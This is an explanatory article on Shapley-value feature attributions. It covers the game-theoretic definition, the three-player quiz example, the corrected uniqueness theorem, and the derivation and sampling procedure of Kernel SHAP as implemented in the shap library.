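# Kernel SHAP and fast model-specific approximations of Shapley feature attributions

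## What is a Shapley value for a feature, and why is it costly to compute?

A Shapley feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's input features. Each feature gets a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output. The rule for the division comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. It became widespread in machine learning after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the numbers SHAP values (for SHapley Additive exPlanations) and proposed faster ways to estimate them. Estimates are in demand because the exact calculation doubles in size with every feature added. Kernel SHAP, the best known of the faster methods, works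 with any model, while others use the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a neural network. By 2025 the paper had over 29,000 citations, according to van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

### From a prediction to a game

Suppose a bank uses a model $f$ that takes $d$ features of a loan applicant, such as income, current debt and number of children, and returns the amount to lend. An applicant with feature values $x$ gets the output $f(x)$ and may want to know how much of it comes from their debt. In a linear model, the coefficient on debt would nearly answer this question. In a large collection of decision trees or a neural network, the effect of debt can depend on income and all the other features, so no such coefficient exists.

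Game theory offers a way around this if we treat the features as players on a team. A *coalition* is a subset $S$ of the features that we treat as present, with the rest absent. A *value function* $v$, also called a game, gives the model's output $v(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are present. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, then $v(N)$ is the prediction $f(x)$, and $v(\emptyset)$, the output with no features present, is the reference output. The *marginal contribution* of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in output when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

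That change usually depends on who is already there. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions it could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights correspond to adding the features one at a time in random order. There are $d!$ possible orders, and in exactly $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of them the members of $S$ come first, in any order among themselves, then $i$, then the rest. The fraction in the formula is therefore the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$, and the Shapley value is the marginal contribution of $i$ averaged over all orders. Every coalition size has the same total weight, $1/d$. There are few very small and very large coalitions, so each of them gets a large share. With ten features, the empty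 coalition has weight 1/10, whereas a particular coalition of four has weight 1/1,260.

### Three men and a prize

Lundberg and Lee illustrate the rule with a short story. Three men answer a quiz and win as many dollars as the best of them has correct answers. A gets 5 right, B gets 4 and C gets none, so the group wins 5 dollars. The value of a coalition is the highest score in it, and an empty coalition wins nothing. Six orders of arrival are possible, and each gives every man a marginal contribution:

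| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A adds 5 if he arrives before B and 1 if he arrives after. B adds 4 if he arrives before A and nothing if he arrives after. Each row sums to 5, the value of the full group minus the value of the empty coalition, so the averages also sum to 5.

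The subset formula gives the same answer. A contributes 5 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 1 to B alone (weight 1/6), 5 to C alone (weight 1/6), and 1 to B and C together (weight 1/3), for a weighted sum of 3. A shortcut is to split the first 4 dollars equally between A and B, since either could have earned them, and give the fifth to A, since only A could have earned it.

Marginal contributions can be negative too. In another of the paper's examples, a sickness score is 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both and 0 when the patient has neither. For a patient with both symptoms, whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5 and the other lowers it by 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1.

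Lundberg and Lee asked people recruited online to divide the credit in both stories, 52 for the quiz and 30 for the sickness score. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two rival methods. However, the comparison used only the most common answer, not the whole spread, and both problems were very small. The result therefore supports the claim that the split looks natural to people who can follow the whole calculation, but it is little evidence about models with hundreds of inputs.

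### The cost of exactness

Three players have eight coalitions, and $d$ features have $2^d$, since each feature is either in or out. The formula gives every coalition a weight above zero, so changing the value of any one of them changes the answer. None can be skipped unless something is known about the value function in advance. With 10 features there are 1,024 coalition values to compute, with 30 about 1.07 billion, and with 100 about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. At a million values per second, this would take 18 minutes for 30 features and about 40 quadrillion years for 100.

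Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast for every game. Particular games can be much easier. Suppose the model is linear, with coefficient $w_i$ on feature $i$, and an absent feature takes its average value $\mu_i$. Then feature $i$ adds $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ to every coalition it joins, so this amount is its Shapley value. The game with the highest score is also easy. Lundberg and Lee solve it for $d$ players in time proportional to $d^2$ by sorting the scores. The faster methods for trees and neural networks are similarly designed to reduce computation by using the model's structure.

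So far the count covers coalition values, and one coalition value may take many model calls. The reason is that a model trained on thirty inputs cannot simply leave out twelve of them. It needs a number in every slot, and somebody has to decide which numbers stand in for the absent features. Four ways of doing this recur in the literature:

- *Single baseline*: absent features take their values from one fixed reference input.
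- *Marginal*: absent features take their values from rows of background data, regardless of the present features, and $v(S)$ is the average output. This value function also goes by the name interventional and, for trees, Background SHAP.
- *Conditional*: absent features follow their distribution given the values of the present ones, and $v(S)$ is the expected output.
- *Path-dependent*: in a decision tree, where a split tests an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by the number of training samples that went each way.

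In symbols, with $x_S$ for the present features' values and $\bar{S}$ for the set of absent ones, a single baseline $b$ gives $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar{S}})$. The marginal value function with $n$ background rows is the mean of $n$ such terms:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\, b^{(k)}_{\bar{S}}\bigr)$$

A baseline therefore requires one model call per coalition, and the marginal version requires one call per background row for each coalition. With 100 background rows and the billion coalitions of a 30-feature model, explaining a single prediction takes 107 billion calls.

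The conditional value function, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, is hard to obtain for another reason. One could average the predictions for the rows of data that match the applicant on every present feature, but few rows match when many features are present. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the data has exactly that height, so the average may cover only that person. Analysts therefore usually fit another model to supply the missing values or the conditional expectation. The path-dependent version needs no background rows, because the tree already stores the counts.

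Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, then simplified that function for practical use. If the features are independent, the conditional expectation equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, averaging its outputs gives the same result as running it once on the average values, so those values can serve as a single baseline. When the features depend on one another, the marginal and conditional value functions generally give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

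Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call exact evaluation generally infeasible above 20 features, though the practical limit depends on the model, the number of background rows and the number of predictions to explain. Twenty features make about a million coalitions, which is feasible with a small model for one prediction against a single baseline. Using a hundred background rows raises that to about 105 million model calls per prediction, and analysts often want explanations for thousands of predictions.

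Researchers were already using sampling to avoid the full computation before 2017. In 2014, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko explained individual predictions with feature contributions that sum to the difference between the prediction and the expected output. They averaged marginal contributions over a random selection of subsets rather than all of them, replacing absent features with values from the training data. Lundberg and Lee call the results Shapley sampling values. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick independently developed a nearly identical estimator in 2016 as part of Quantitative Input Influence, a wider framework for measuring how much an input, or a group of inputs, affects an output under a stated intervention. Both methods estimate each feature's contribution separately, so model calls made for one feature don't help estimate the others.

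### One form for six methods

The 2017 paper treats any explanation of a prediction as a model in its own right, simpler than the one it explains. An *additive feature attribution method*, in its terms, is one whose explanation model is a linear function of binary variables:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ if it is absent. The constant $\phi_0$ is the starting point, and $\phi_i is the amount feature $i$ adds when it is present. A feature may be a single number, a word in a text, or a patch of an image.

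Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. Three already used Shapley's formula: Shapley sampling values, Quantitative Input Influence, and the older Shapley regression values of Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin, who retrained a linear model on every subset of its features. The other three, LIME, DeepLIFT, and layer-wise relevance propagation, were not derived from the formula. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as attributions. DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network to distribute the difference between its outputs for the actual input and a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. Because the six methods share the linear form but produce different coefficients,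 Lundberg and Lee name three properties that the coefficients should have.

*Local accuracy* requires the starting point and the attributions to add up to the prediction, so $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = f(x)$. *Missingness* requires a feature that is missing from the input being explained to receive an attribution of zero. It has no effect when no features are missing, and all six methods satisfy it anyway. *Consistency* requires that if feature $i$ contributes at least as much to every coalition in a new model as in the old one, its attribution does not fall.

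Rules that seem reasonable can fail these tests. If each of the three men received what the group would lose without him, A would get 1 dollar and the others nothing. The other 4 dollars would go to nobody, which violates local accuracy. If they instead shared the prize in proportion to what each could win alone, A would get 2.78 dollars and B 2.22, which add up to the full 5. But if C then brought in a separate 9 dollars unrelated to the quiz, A's share of the new total of 14 would rise to 3.89, even though his marginal contributions hadn't changed. Taking the 9 dollars away again would lower his share while his contributions stayed the same, which violates consistency. A's Shapley value is 3 dollars with or without C's extra money.

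Theorem 1 of the paper states that only one additive feature attribution method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its coefficients are the Shapley values. The paper bases this on a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young, who proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule for dividing the value of a cooperative game. Efficiency means that the shares sum to the value of the whole group, and it corresponds to local accuracy. Strong monotonicity corresponds to consistency. Symmetry means that interchangeable players receive equal shares. Missingness has no counterpart in Young's theorem and extends the result to inputs with missing features.

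These few conditions determine the shares completely, and the reason is easiest to see in Shapley's own characterisation. It keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces monotonicity with two others: a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, so are the shares. As Sarpong and Commey recount the proof, every game is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which pays 1 if all the members of some group $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. In a simple game, players outside $T$ add nothing and get nothing, and the members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they must split the 1 equally. Adding these shares with the same weights gives the shares in any other game. The three-man game, for instance, equals 5 times the game "A is present", plus 4 times "B is present", minus 4 times "A and B are both present", so A's share is 5 − 2 = 3 and B's is 4 − 2 = 2.

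That argument requires symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee leave out of their list because they mistakenly believed that consistency implies it. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample in which the features always join in one fixed order and each receives its marginal contribution in that order. In the three-man game, with B always first, A would get 1 and B would get 4. The shares sum to 5, and no man's share can fall when his contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. This method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but it does not give the Shapley value. The thesis shows that it violates symmetry using two features that are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. The fixed order gives them 2 and 1, even though they are interchangeable.

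Aaron Fisher makes a more general version of the objection in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, proving that any weighted average over the orders of arrival meets the conditions of Theorem 1 as printed. He and van Batenburg trace the mistake to the same step of the original proof, which swaps two features and assumes that their names do not matter.

Van Batenburg repairs the theorem by proving that local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency uniquely determine the Shapley values if symmetry and consistency refer only to the features present in the input. The thesis also corrects the theorem's printed formula, which attaches the weights for coalitions without feature $i$ to coalitions that include it. For an input with no missing features, the printed formula contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Fisher calls this a small typo and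 notes that the paper's errata list it.

Whether symmetry is a harmless addition depends on what the user knows. Fisher imagines an analyst who estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19. The estimate starts at 0.10 and reaches 0.98 once the analyst knows that the worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a swab. The fever contributes about 0.07 on average over the six orders in which the analyst could learn these facts. But clinics rarely take the swab before checking for fever and cough, and the fever contributes 0.10 if only the orders that end with the swab count. Equal weights are the obvious choice for someone with no reason to prefer one order to another, and every method under the SHAP name aims to compute the equally weighted average.

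Lundberg and Lee's theorem guarantees uniqueness only "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, once we have defined what the model outputs when features are absent. A single baseline, a marginal average and a conditional expectation define this output differently, so they are different value functions, and each has its own unique set of Shapley values. As Chen and colleagues stress, each set satisfies the axioms for its own value function. The axioms therefore cannot determine which value function to use.

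## How can a weighted linear regression return Shapley values?

Once an analyst has chosen a value function, Shapley values can be calculated directly from Shapley's formula, but this usually takes far too much computation. Kernel SHAP replaces the formula with a linear regression that has the same answer. It builds on LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016.

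Suppose a classifier judges a film review to be positive, and we want to know which words were responsible. LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each shortened review, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain. With an image, it removes patches instead of words and fills each gap with an average of the neighbouring pixels. The fitted model has the additive form $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, and LIME chooses it by minimising

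$$L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

The loss $L$ is the sum of $g$'s squared errors on the altered copies, each multiplied by a weight $\pi$. The penalty $\Omega$ favours simple explanations, such as those that use few words. LIME sets the weights with an exponential function that decreases with a copy's distance from the original, because it aims to describe the model's behaviour near one input.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin chose the weights and the penalty by judgement. Lundberg and Lee point out that the resulting coefficients are not the Shapley values and therefore violate local accuracy, consistency or both. They then ask whether a different loss, weighting and penalty would make the same regression return Shapley values.

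### The Shapley kernel

Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper gives the answer. Use squared error, drop the penalty, and give every coalition of $s$ features the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

If we use these weights to fit $g$ to the values of all $2^d$ coalitions, the coefficients $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ are exactly the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP is named after the weighting function, which is called the *Shapley kernel*.

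| Features $d$ | Coalition size $s$ | Coalitions of each size | Weight of each coalition | Total weight of each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 or 9 | 10 | 1/10 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 or 8 | 45 | 1/80 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3 or 7 | 120 | 1/280 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 4 or 6 | 210 | 1/560 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 1/700 | 0.36 |

The weights form a U when plotted against coalition size. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 make up 2% of the coalitions in the table but have 39% of the total weight.

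The Shapley kernel gives equal weight to a coalition with only one feature present and a coalition with only one feature absent, although the first alters the input heavily and the second only lightly. This is very different from LIME's idea of a local explanation, in which the exponential kernel gives the second much more weight.

The U shape makes every coalition size count equally when the regression compares two features, as in Shapley's formula. The regression can distinguish feature $i$ from feature $j$ only through coalitions that contain one and lack the other. A random coalition of size $s$ contains $i$ and lacks $j$ with probability $s(d-s)/(d(d-1))$, which is highest for middle sizes. The total weight of all coalitions of size $s$ is $(d-1)/(s(d-s))$. The product of the two is $1/d$ for every size, so the kernel exactly offsets the advantage of the middle sizes.

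Another form of the kernel is $1/\binom{d-2}{s-1}$, which gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1 for four features. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the two forms differ only by a constant factor. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not move the minimum, so the fitted coefficients are the same.

The theorem holds for any value function. With several background rows, an analyst can average the model's outputs for each coalition and run one regression. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that running a separate regression for each row and averaging the coefficients gives the same result.

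### Two infinite weights

The table leaves out the empty coalition and the full one. At $s = 0$ and $s = d$ the denominator of the kernel is zero, so the weight is infinite. Any error at either coalition, however small, would then outweigh all the other errors together, and the fit has to be exact at both. With no features present, $g$ equals $\phi_0$, and with all of them present it equals $\phi_0$ plus every coefficient. The infinite weights thus amount to two equations:

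$$\phi_0 = v(\emptyset), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

Together they guarantee local accuracy, which LIME's finite weights do not.

Because a computer cannot multiply by infinity, Lundberg and Lee use the two equations to eliminate two of the unknowns before fitting. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), which extends the regression to interactions between features, instead gives the two coalitions a very large finite weight and includes a proof that this also leads to the Shapley values.

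The quiz game of the three men, in which a coalition wins its highest score (5 for A, 4 for B, 0 for C), is small enough to solve by hand in this way. With three players the kernel is 1/3 for both sizes 1 and 2, so the six coalitions in the middle count equally and we can ignore their weights. The constraints give $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_C = 5 - \phi_A - \phi_B$. Substituting these leaves a sum of squared errors in two unknowns:

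$$(5-\phi_A)^2 + (4-\phi_B)^2 + 2(5-\phi_A-\phi_B)^2 + \phi_B^2 + (\phi_A-1)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each unknown to zero gives $2\phi_A + \phi_B = 8$ and $\phi_A + 2\phi_B = 7$. The solution is $\phi_A = 3$ and $\phi_B = 2$, which leaves $\phi_C = 0$. Averaging over the six orders of arrival gave the same Shapley values.

| Coalition | Wins | Sum of fitted shares | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
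| A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A and C | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even though the fit is poor. Four of the six coalitions win 2 dollars more than the sum of their members' shares, and no other division of the 5 dollars has a smaller sum of squared errors. Exact SHAP values therefore don't reliably predict what the model does when only some features are present. The explanation model has to match the model's output at only two coalitions, and it may be far off at all the others.

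### Why the coefficients are Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee's intuition for the theorem is that a Shapley value is a difference of means, because it compares the average output with a feature to the average output without it. The mean of a set of data points is also the number with the smallest total squared distance from them, so they argue that it is natural to look for weights that make least squares return the means in Shapley's formula. The algebra that confirms the result is short if we start from the constrained form in *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021).

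**The problem.** Write $\Delta = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ for the amount to divide. The regression has to minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \pi(|S|)\Bigl(v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = \Delta$$

Dividing every weight by the total weight $Q = \sum_{k=1}^{d-1} \frac{d-1}{k(d-k)}$ turns the weights into probabilities without changing where the minimum is. If $Z$ is a random coalition, written as a vector of zeros and ones, that takes each value with probability $\pi/Q$, then the sum above becomes an expected squared error.

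Expanding the square produces the matrix $A = \mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top]$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that $Z$ contains both $i$ and $j$. The $i$th diagonal entry is the probability that $Z$ contains $i$. This is 1/2, because a coalition and its complement have the same weight and exactly one of them contains $i$. The off-diagonal entries all equal the same constant $c$, because the kernel depends only on coalition size. For three features $c$ is 1/6, and for four it is 5/22.

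Covert and Lee find no simple closed form for $c$ in general, though a computer can calculate it with a sum of about $d$ terms. Fortunately the solution depends only on the gap $\delta = 1/2 - c$, which is the probability that $Z$ contains $i$ and lacks $j$. Each of the $d-1$ sizes contributes $1/d$ to this gap before we divide by the total weight, as the explanation of the U showed, so

$$\delta = \frac{d-1}{d\,Q}$$

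*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) has the same gap, $(d-1)/d$, for the weights before division.

**The solution.** A Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ takes care of the constraint. Let $b_i = \mathbb{E}[Z_i(v(Z) - v(\emptyset))]$, which is the average gain over the empty coalition, counting only coalitions that contain $i$ and setting the rest to zero. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $A\phi + \nu\mathbf{1} = b$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Covert and Lee solve this for any invertible $A$:

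$$\phi = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1} b - \Delta}{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

For the matrix at hand we can avoid the inverse. Row $i$ of the system contains $\frac{1}{2}\phi_i$ plus $c$ times all the other coefficients, which sum to $\Delta - \phi_i$. The row therefore reads

$$\delta\phi_i + c\Delta + \nu = b_i$$

Subtracting the average of all $d$ rows removes $c$ and $\nu$ together. With $\bar b$ for the average of the $b_i$, this leaves

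$$\phi_i = \frac{\Delta}{d} + \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\delta}$$

Each feature's attribution is an equal share of the total, adjusted up or down according to how the values of coalitions that include it compare with the values of coalitions that include other features.

**A difference of means.** Let $m_i$ be the average value of coalitions that contain $i$ minus the average value of those that lack it, both under the kernel's probabilities. Because $Z$ contains each feature half the time, $b_i$ equals $m_i/4$ plus a number that is the same for all features and cancels in $b_i - \bar b$. The solution then becomes

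$$\phi_i = \frac{m_i}{4\delta} + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(\Delta - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{m_j}{4\delta}\Bigr)$$

The first term is a rescaled difference of means. The first terms for all the features do not generally add up to $\Delta$, and the second term divides the remainder equally among the features.

In the quiz game, coalitions with A win 5 dollars on average and those without him win 8/3, so $m_A = 7/3$. The same calculation gives $m_B = 1$ and $m_C = -5/3$. With $\delta = 1/3$, multiplying by $1/(4\delta) = 3/4$ gives 1.75, 0.75 and −1.25, which add up to 1.25. That leaves 3.75 of the 5 dollars to split equally, or 1.25 per player. Adding 1.25 to each number gives the Shapley values of A, B and C, which are 3, 2 and 0.

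**The match with Shapley's formula.** It remains to check how much each coalition value counts in $\phi_i$. If $S$ has $s$ features and contains $i$, then $v(S)$ enters $b_i$ with the factor $\pi(s)/Q$ and enters the average $\bar b$ with $s/d$ times that factor. Its coefficient in $\phi_i$ is therefore

$$\frac{\pi(s)}{Q\,\delta}\Bigl(1 - \frac{s}{d}\Bigr) = \frac{d}{\binom{d}{s}s(d-s)} \cdot \frac{d-s}{d} = \frac{(s-1)!\,(d-s)!}{d!}$$

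This is the weight in Shapley's formula on the step where $i$ joins the other $s-1$ members of $S$. If $S$ lacks $i$, the same steps give $-s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$. This is the weight on the step where $i$ joins $S$, with a minus sign because the formula subtracts the coalition's value before $i$ joins. The term $\Delta/d$ gives the coefficients of the two remaining coalitions, $1/d$ for the full one and $-1/d$ for the empty one. Every coalition value therefore has the same coefficient in the regression solution as in Shapley's formula, so the two agree for every game.

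Herren and colleagues match the coefficients in a similar way and write out all the matrices for three features. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) instead checks only the games in which one coalition has value 1 and all others have value 0. This is enough because every game is a weighted sum of these, and both the Shapley values and the regression solution are linear in $v$.

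Among weights that depend only on coalition size, only $\pi$ and its constant multiples return Shapley values for every game. If we keep the two constraints and replace $\pi$ with any other such weights, the coefficient of $v(S)$ is still proportional to the weight times $d-s$. This coefficient can equal Shapley's weight for every $s$ only if the new weights are a constant multiple of $\pi$.

### What happens with other weights

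The wrong weights can still return the Shapley values for a particular game, as they do for the quiz game. Fitting a linear model with an intercept to all eight coalitions, including the empty and full ones, with equal weights again gives coefficients of 3, 2 and 0. The only sign of the error is the intercept, which is 1 even though the empty coalition wins nothing. As a result, the model predicts a prize of 6 dollars for the full group instead of 5.

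In the quiz game, the coefficients still equal the Shapley values under equal weights because the game has no interaction among more than two players. They differ from the Shapley values in a game that pays 1 only if all three players are present. With equal weights, each coefficient in this game is the average value of the four coalitions that contain the player, 1/4, minus the average of the four that don't, 0. The intercept is −1/4, so the fitted value of the full coalition is 1/2, half of what the players earn. With the Shapley kernel, the constraint makes the coefficients sum to 1, and because the players are interchangeable, each coefficient is 1/3.

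An unconstrained fit with equal weights gives the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value, a result that Faigle and Grabisch (2016) credit to Hammer and Holzman in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*. The Banzhaf value is the simple average of a player's marginal contributions to all the coalitions it could join. In the game above, a player adds 1 to one coalition out of four. The Banzhaf value treats interchangeable players alike and gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, but the shares need not sum to the value of the group.

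With only three players, the kernel gives equal weight to every coalition except the empty and full ones, so this example tests only the constraints. With four players, the kernel's U shape matters too. Suppose the game pays 1 if players 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and player 4 makes no difference. If the regression keeps both constraints but gives the other 14 coalitions equal weights, players 1, 2 and 3 get 5/16 each and player 4 gets 1/16, although player 4 should get 0. With the kernel's weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for coalitions of one, two and three players, the same regression gives 1/3 to each of the first three players and 0 to the fourth.

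Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule for dividing the value of a game solves some least-squares problem, and that every least-squares problem with linear constraints yields a linear rule. The weights and constraints determine which rule. The fact that the Shapley value solves a least-squares problem is therefore no reason to prefer it to other linear rules. The case for the Shapley kernel depends on the case for the Shapley value, so someone who rejects one of the Shapley value's axioms has no reason to prefer this kernel to another.

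In a real model, the effect of the choice of weights depends on the model's interactions. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, compared LIME with their regression on two decision trees, explaining one input for each. For a tree that used 3 of 100 features, the two methods gave contributions of noticeably different sizes. For a tree that used all 10 of its features, even the direction of some effects differed. Lundberg and Lee attribute the disagreement to the kernel. However, they used LIME's own software and a penalised regression for the Shapley values, so other differences may have contributed. Two inputs are also too few to show how often the sign would flip in practice.

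### The regression before SHAP

Abraham Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988, long before Kernel SHAP was published in 2017, that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. In a chapter on solutions of cooperative games, they solved the constrained problem for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size and identified the Shapley value as a special case. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) traces the result to Theorem 3 of that chapter and extends it to groups of players.

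Later accounts can misstate the formula for the weights. Faigle and Grabisch print the special case as $\binom{d-2}{s-1}$, but the correct weight is the reciprocal. With four players, their version would give coalitions of two players twice the weight of coalitions of one or three, instead of half. This appears to be a slip, since their version does not produce Shapley values.

Dragan, in *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, traces the general problem to 1968 work by M. Keane, who later co-authored the 1988 chapter with Charnes. Keane took the difference between each coalition's worth and the total its members receive, and minimised the weighted sum of the squared deviations of these differences from their average. Subtracting the average doesn't change the solution if the weights depend only on coalition size, because the payments have a fixed total.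 In 1998 Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo named the solutions *least square values* and described them by axioms.

Lundberg and Lee seem to have reached the kernel independently. Their 2016 workshop paper states the same formula without a proof and does not cite Charnes. It calls the attributions expectation Shapley values, or ES values, and presents the kernel as a principled replacement for LIME's. It also assumes symmetry, the condition missing from the 2017 theorem. In a footnote to the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee say they discovered the equivalent constrained formulation from econometrics while preparing the manuscript.

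The 2017 paper added a proof, in its supplement, and the names SHAP and Kernel SHAP. The purpose of the regression was new. In 1988, Charnes and colleagues had used least squares to characterise solutions of a game whose coalition values were known. Lundberg and Lee applied it to a model's predictions, where computing each coalition value requires running the model. They also recognised LIME as a regression of the same kind with different weights.

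The regression saves no computation if it uses every coalition. According to Lundberg and Lee, its running time is then on the order of $2^d + d^3$, where the first term comes from the coalitions and the second from solving the linear system. But a regression, unlike Shapley's formula, does not need every data point. Analysts routinely fit $d$ coefficients to far fewer than $2^d$ observations, and each observation helps to estimate all the coefficients.

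## How does Kernel SHAP estimate the values from a limited number of model calls?

Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions instead of all of them. It draws coalitions with large kernel weights more often, so most model calls are used to evaluate the coalitions that most affect the fit.

### From a budget to an estimate

To explain the prediction for a loan applicant, the analyst chooses a budget $m$, the number of coalitions to evaluate. The procedure is then:

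1. Run the model on every background row and average the outputs to get $v(\emptyset)$. Run it on the applicant to get $v(N)$.
2. Draw a coalition size $s$ between 1 and $d-1$, with probability proportional to $(d-1)/(s(d-s))$. Then pick $s$ of the $d$ features at random.
3. Copy every background row and overwrite the features in the coalition with the applicant's values. Run the model on the copies and average the outputs to get $v(S)$.
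4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Fit the linear model to the sampled values by least squares, with the constraint that the coefficients sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

Suppose the coalition contains income and debt, and one background row belongs to a person with three children. The copy then describes someone who has three children and the applicant's income and debt. Olsen and Jullum (2024) explain in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* that drawing a coalition's size before its features avoids having to list all the coalitions.

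Every draw has the same weight in the regression because the drawing probabilities already include the kernel. A coalition drawn twice therefore counts twice. If we also multiplied each squared error by the kernel, we would apply the kernel twice, and in general the estimates would not approach the Shapley values however many coalitions we drew.

The quiz game shows what a very small sample does. The true shares of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Suppose the three draws are A alone (who wins 5), B alone (who wins 4), and A with C (who win 5). The regression has to minimise

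$$(5-\phi_A)^2 + (4-\phi_B)^2 + (5-\phi_A-\phi_C)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_A+\phi_B+\phi_C = 5$$

The solution is 5 for A, 2 for B and −2 for C. A's share is too large, and C's is negative even though C never adds anything. The shares still sum to 5, because the constraint holds for any sample. Local accuracy therefore doesn't show that the individual attributions are correct.

The number of model calls is the number of sampled coalitions (the budget) times the number of background rows, plus the calls for the empty and full coalitions. With 30 features, 100 background rows and a budget of 2,108 coalitions, explaining one prediction takes 210,800 calls, plus 100 for the empty coalition and one for the full coalition. The exact calculation takes about 107 billion, roughly half a million times as many. Explaining 1,000 applicants takes about 211 million calls, but some of the other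 calculations don't have to be repeated for each applicant. Olsen and Jullum write the solution as a matrix times the vector of coalition values. The matrix depends only on the sampled coalitions and their weights, so an analyst who uses the same coalitions for every applicant can calculate it once.

### What the library adds

Most people run Kernel SHAP through the Python library shap, which has several features that are not in the 2017 paper. According to its current documentation, the default budget is $2d + 2048$ coalitions for $d$ features, or 2,108 for the 30 features in the example. This default hardly grows with the number of features and doesn't depend on how accurate the estimates need to be. *KernelSHAP*, a guide from the software company Seldon, encourages users to experiment with the budget to balance accuracy against running time.

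The library considers coalition sizes in pairs, starting with the most heavily weighted, 1 and $d-1$, then 2 and $d-2$, and so on towards the middle. It includes every coalition in a pair if random sampling would be expected to draw from that pair at least as many times as there are coalitions in it. When a pair fails this test, the library samples from that pair and all the remaining sizes.

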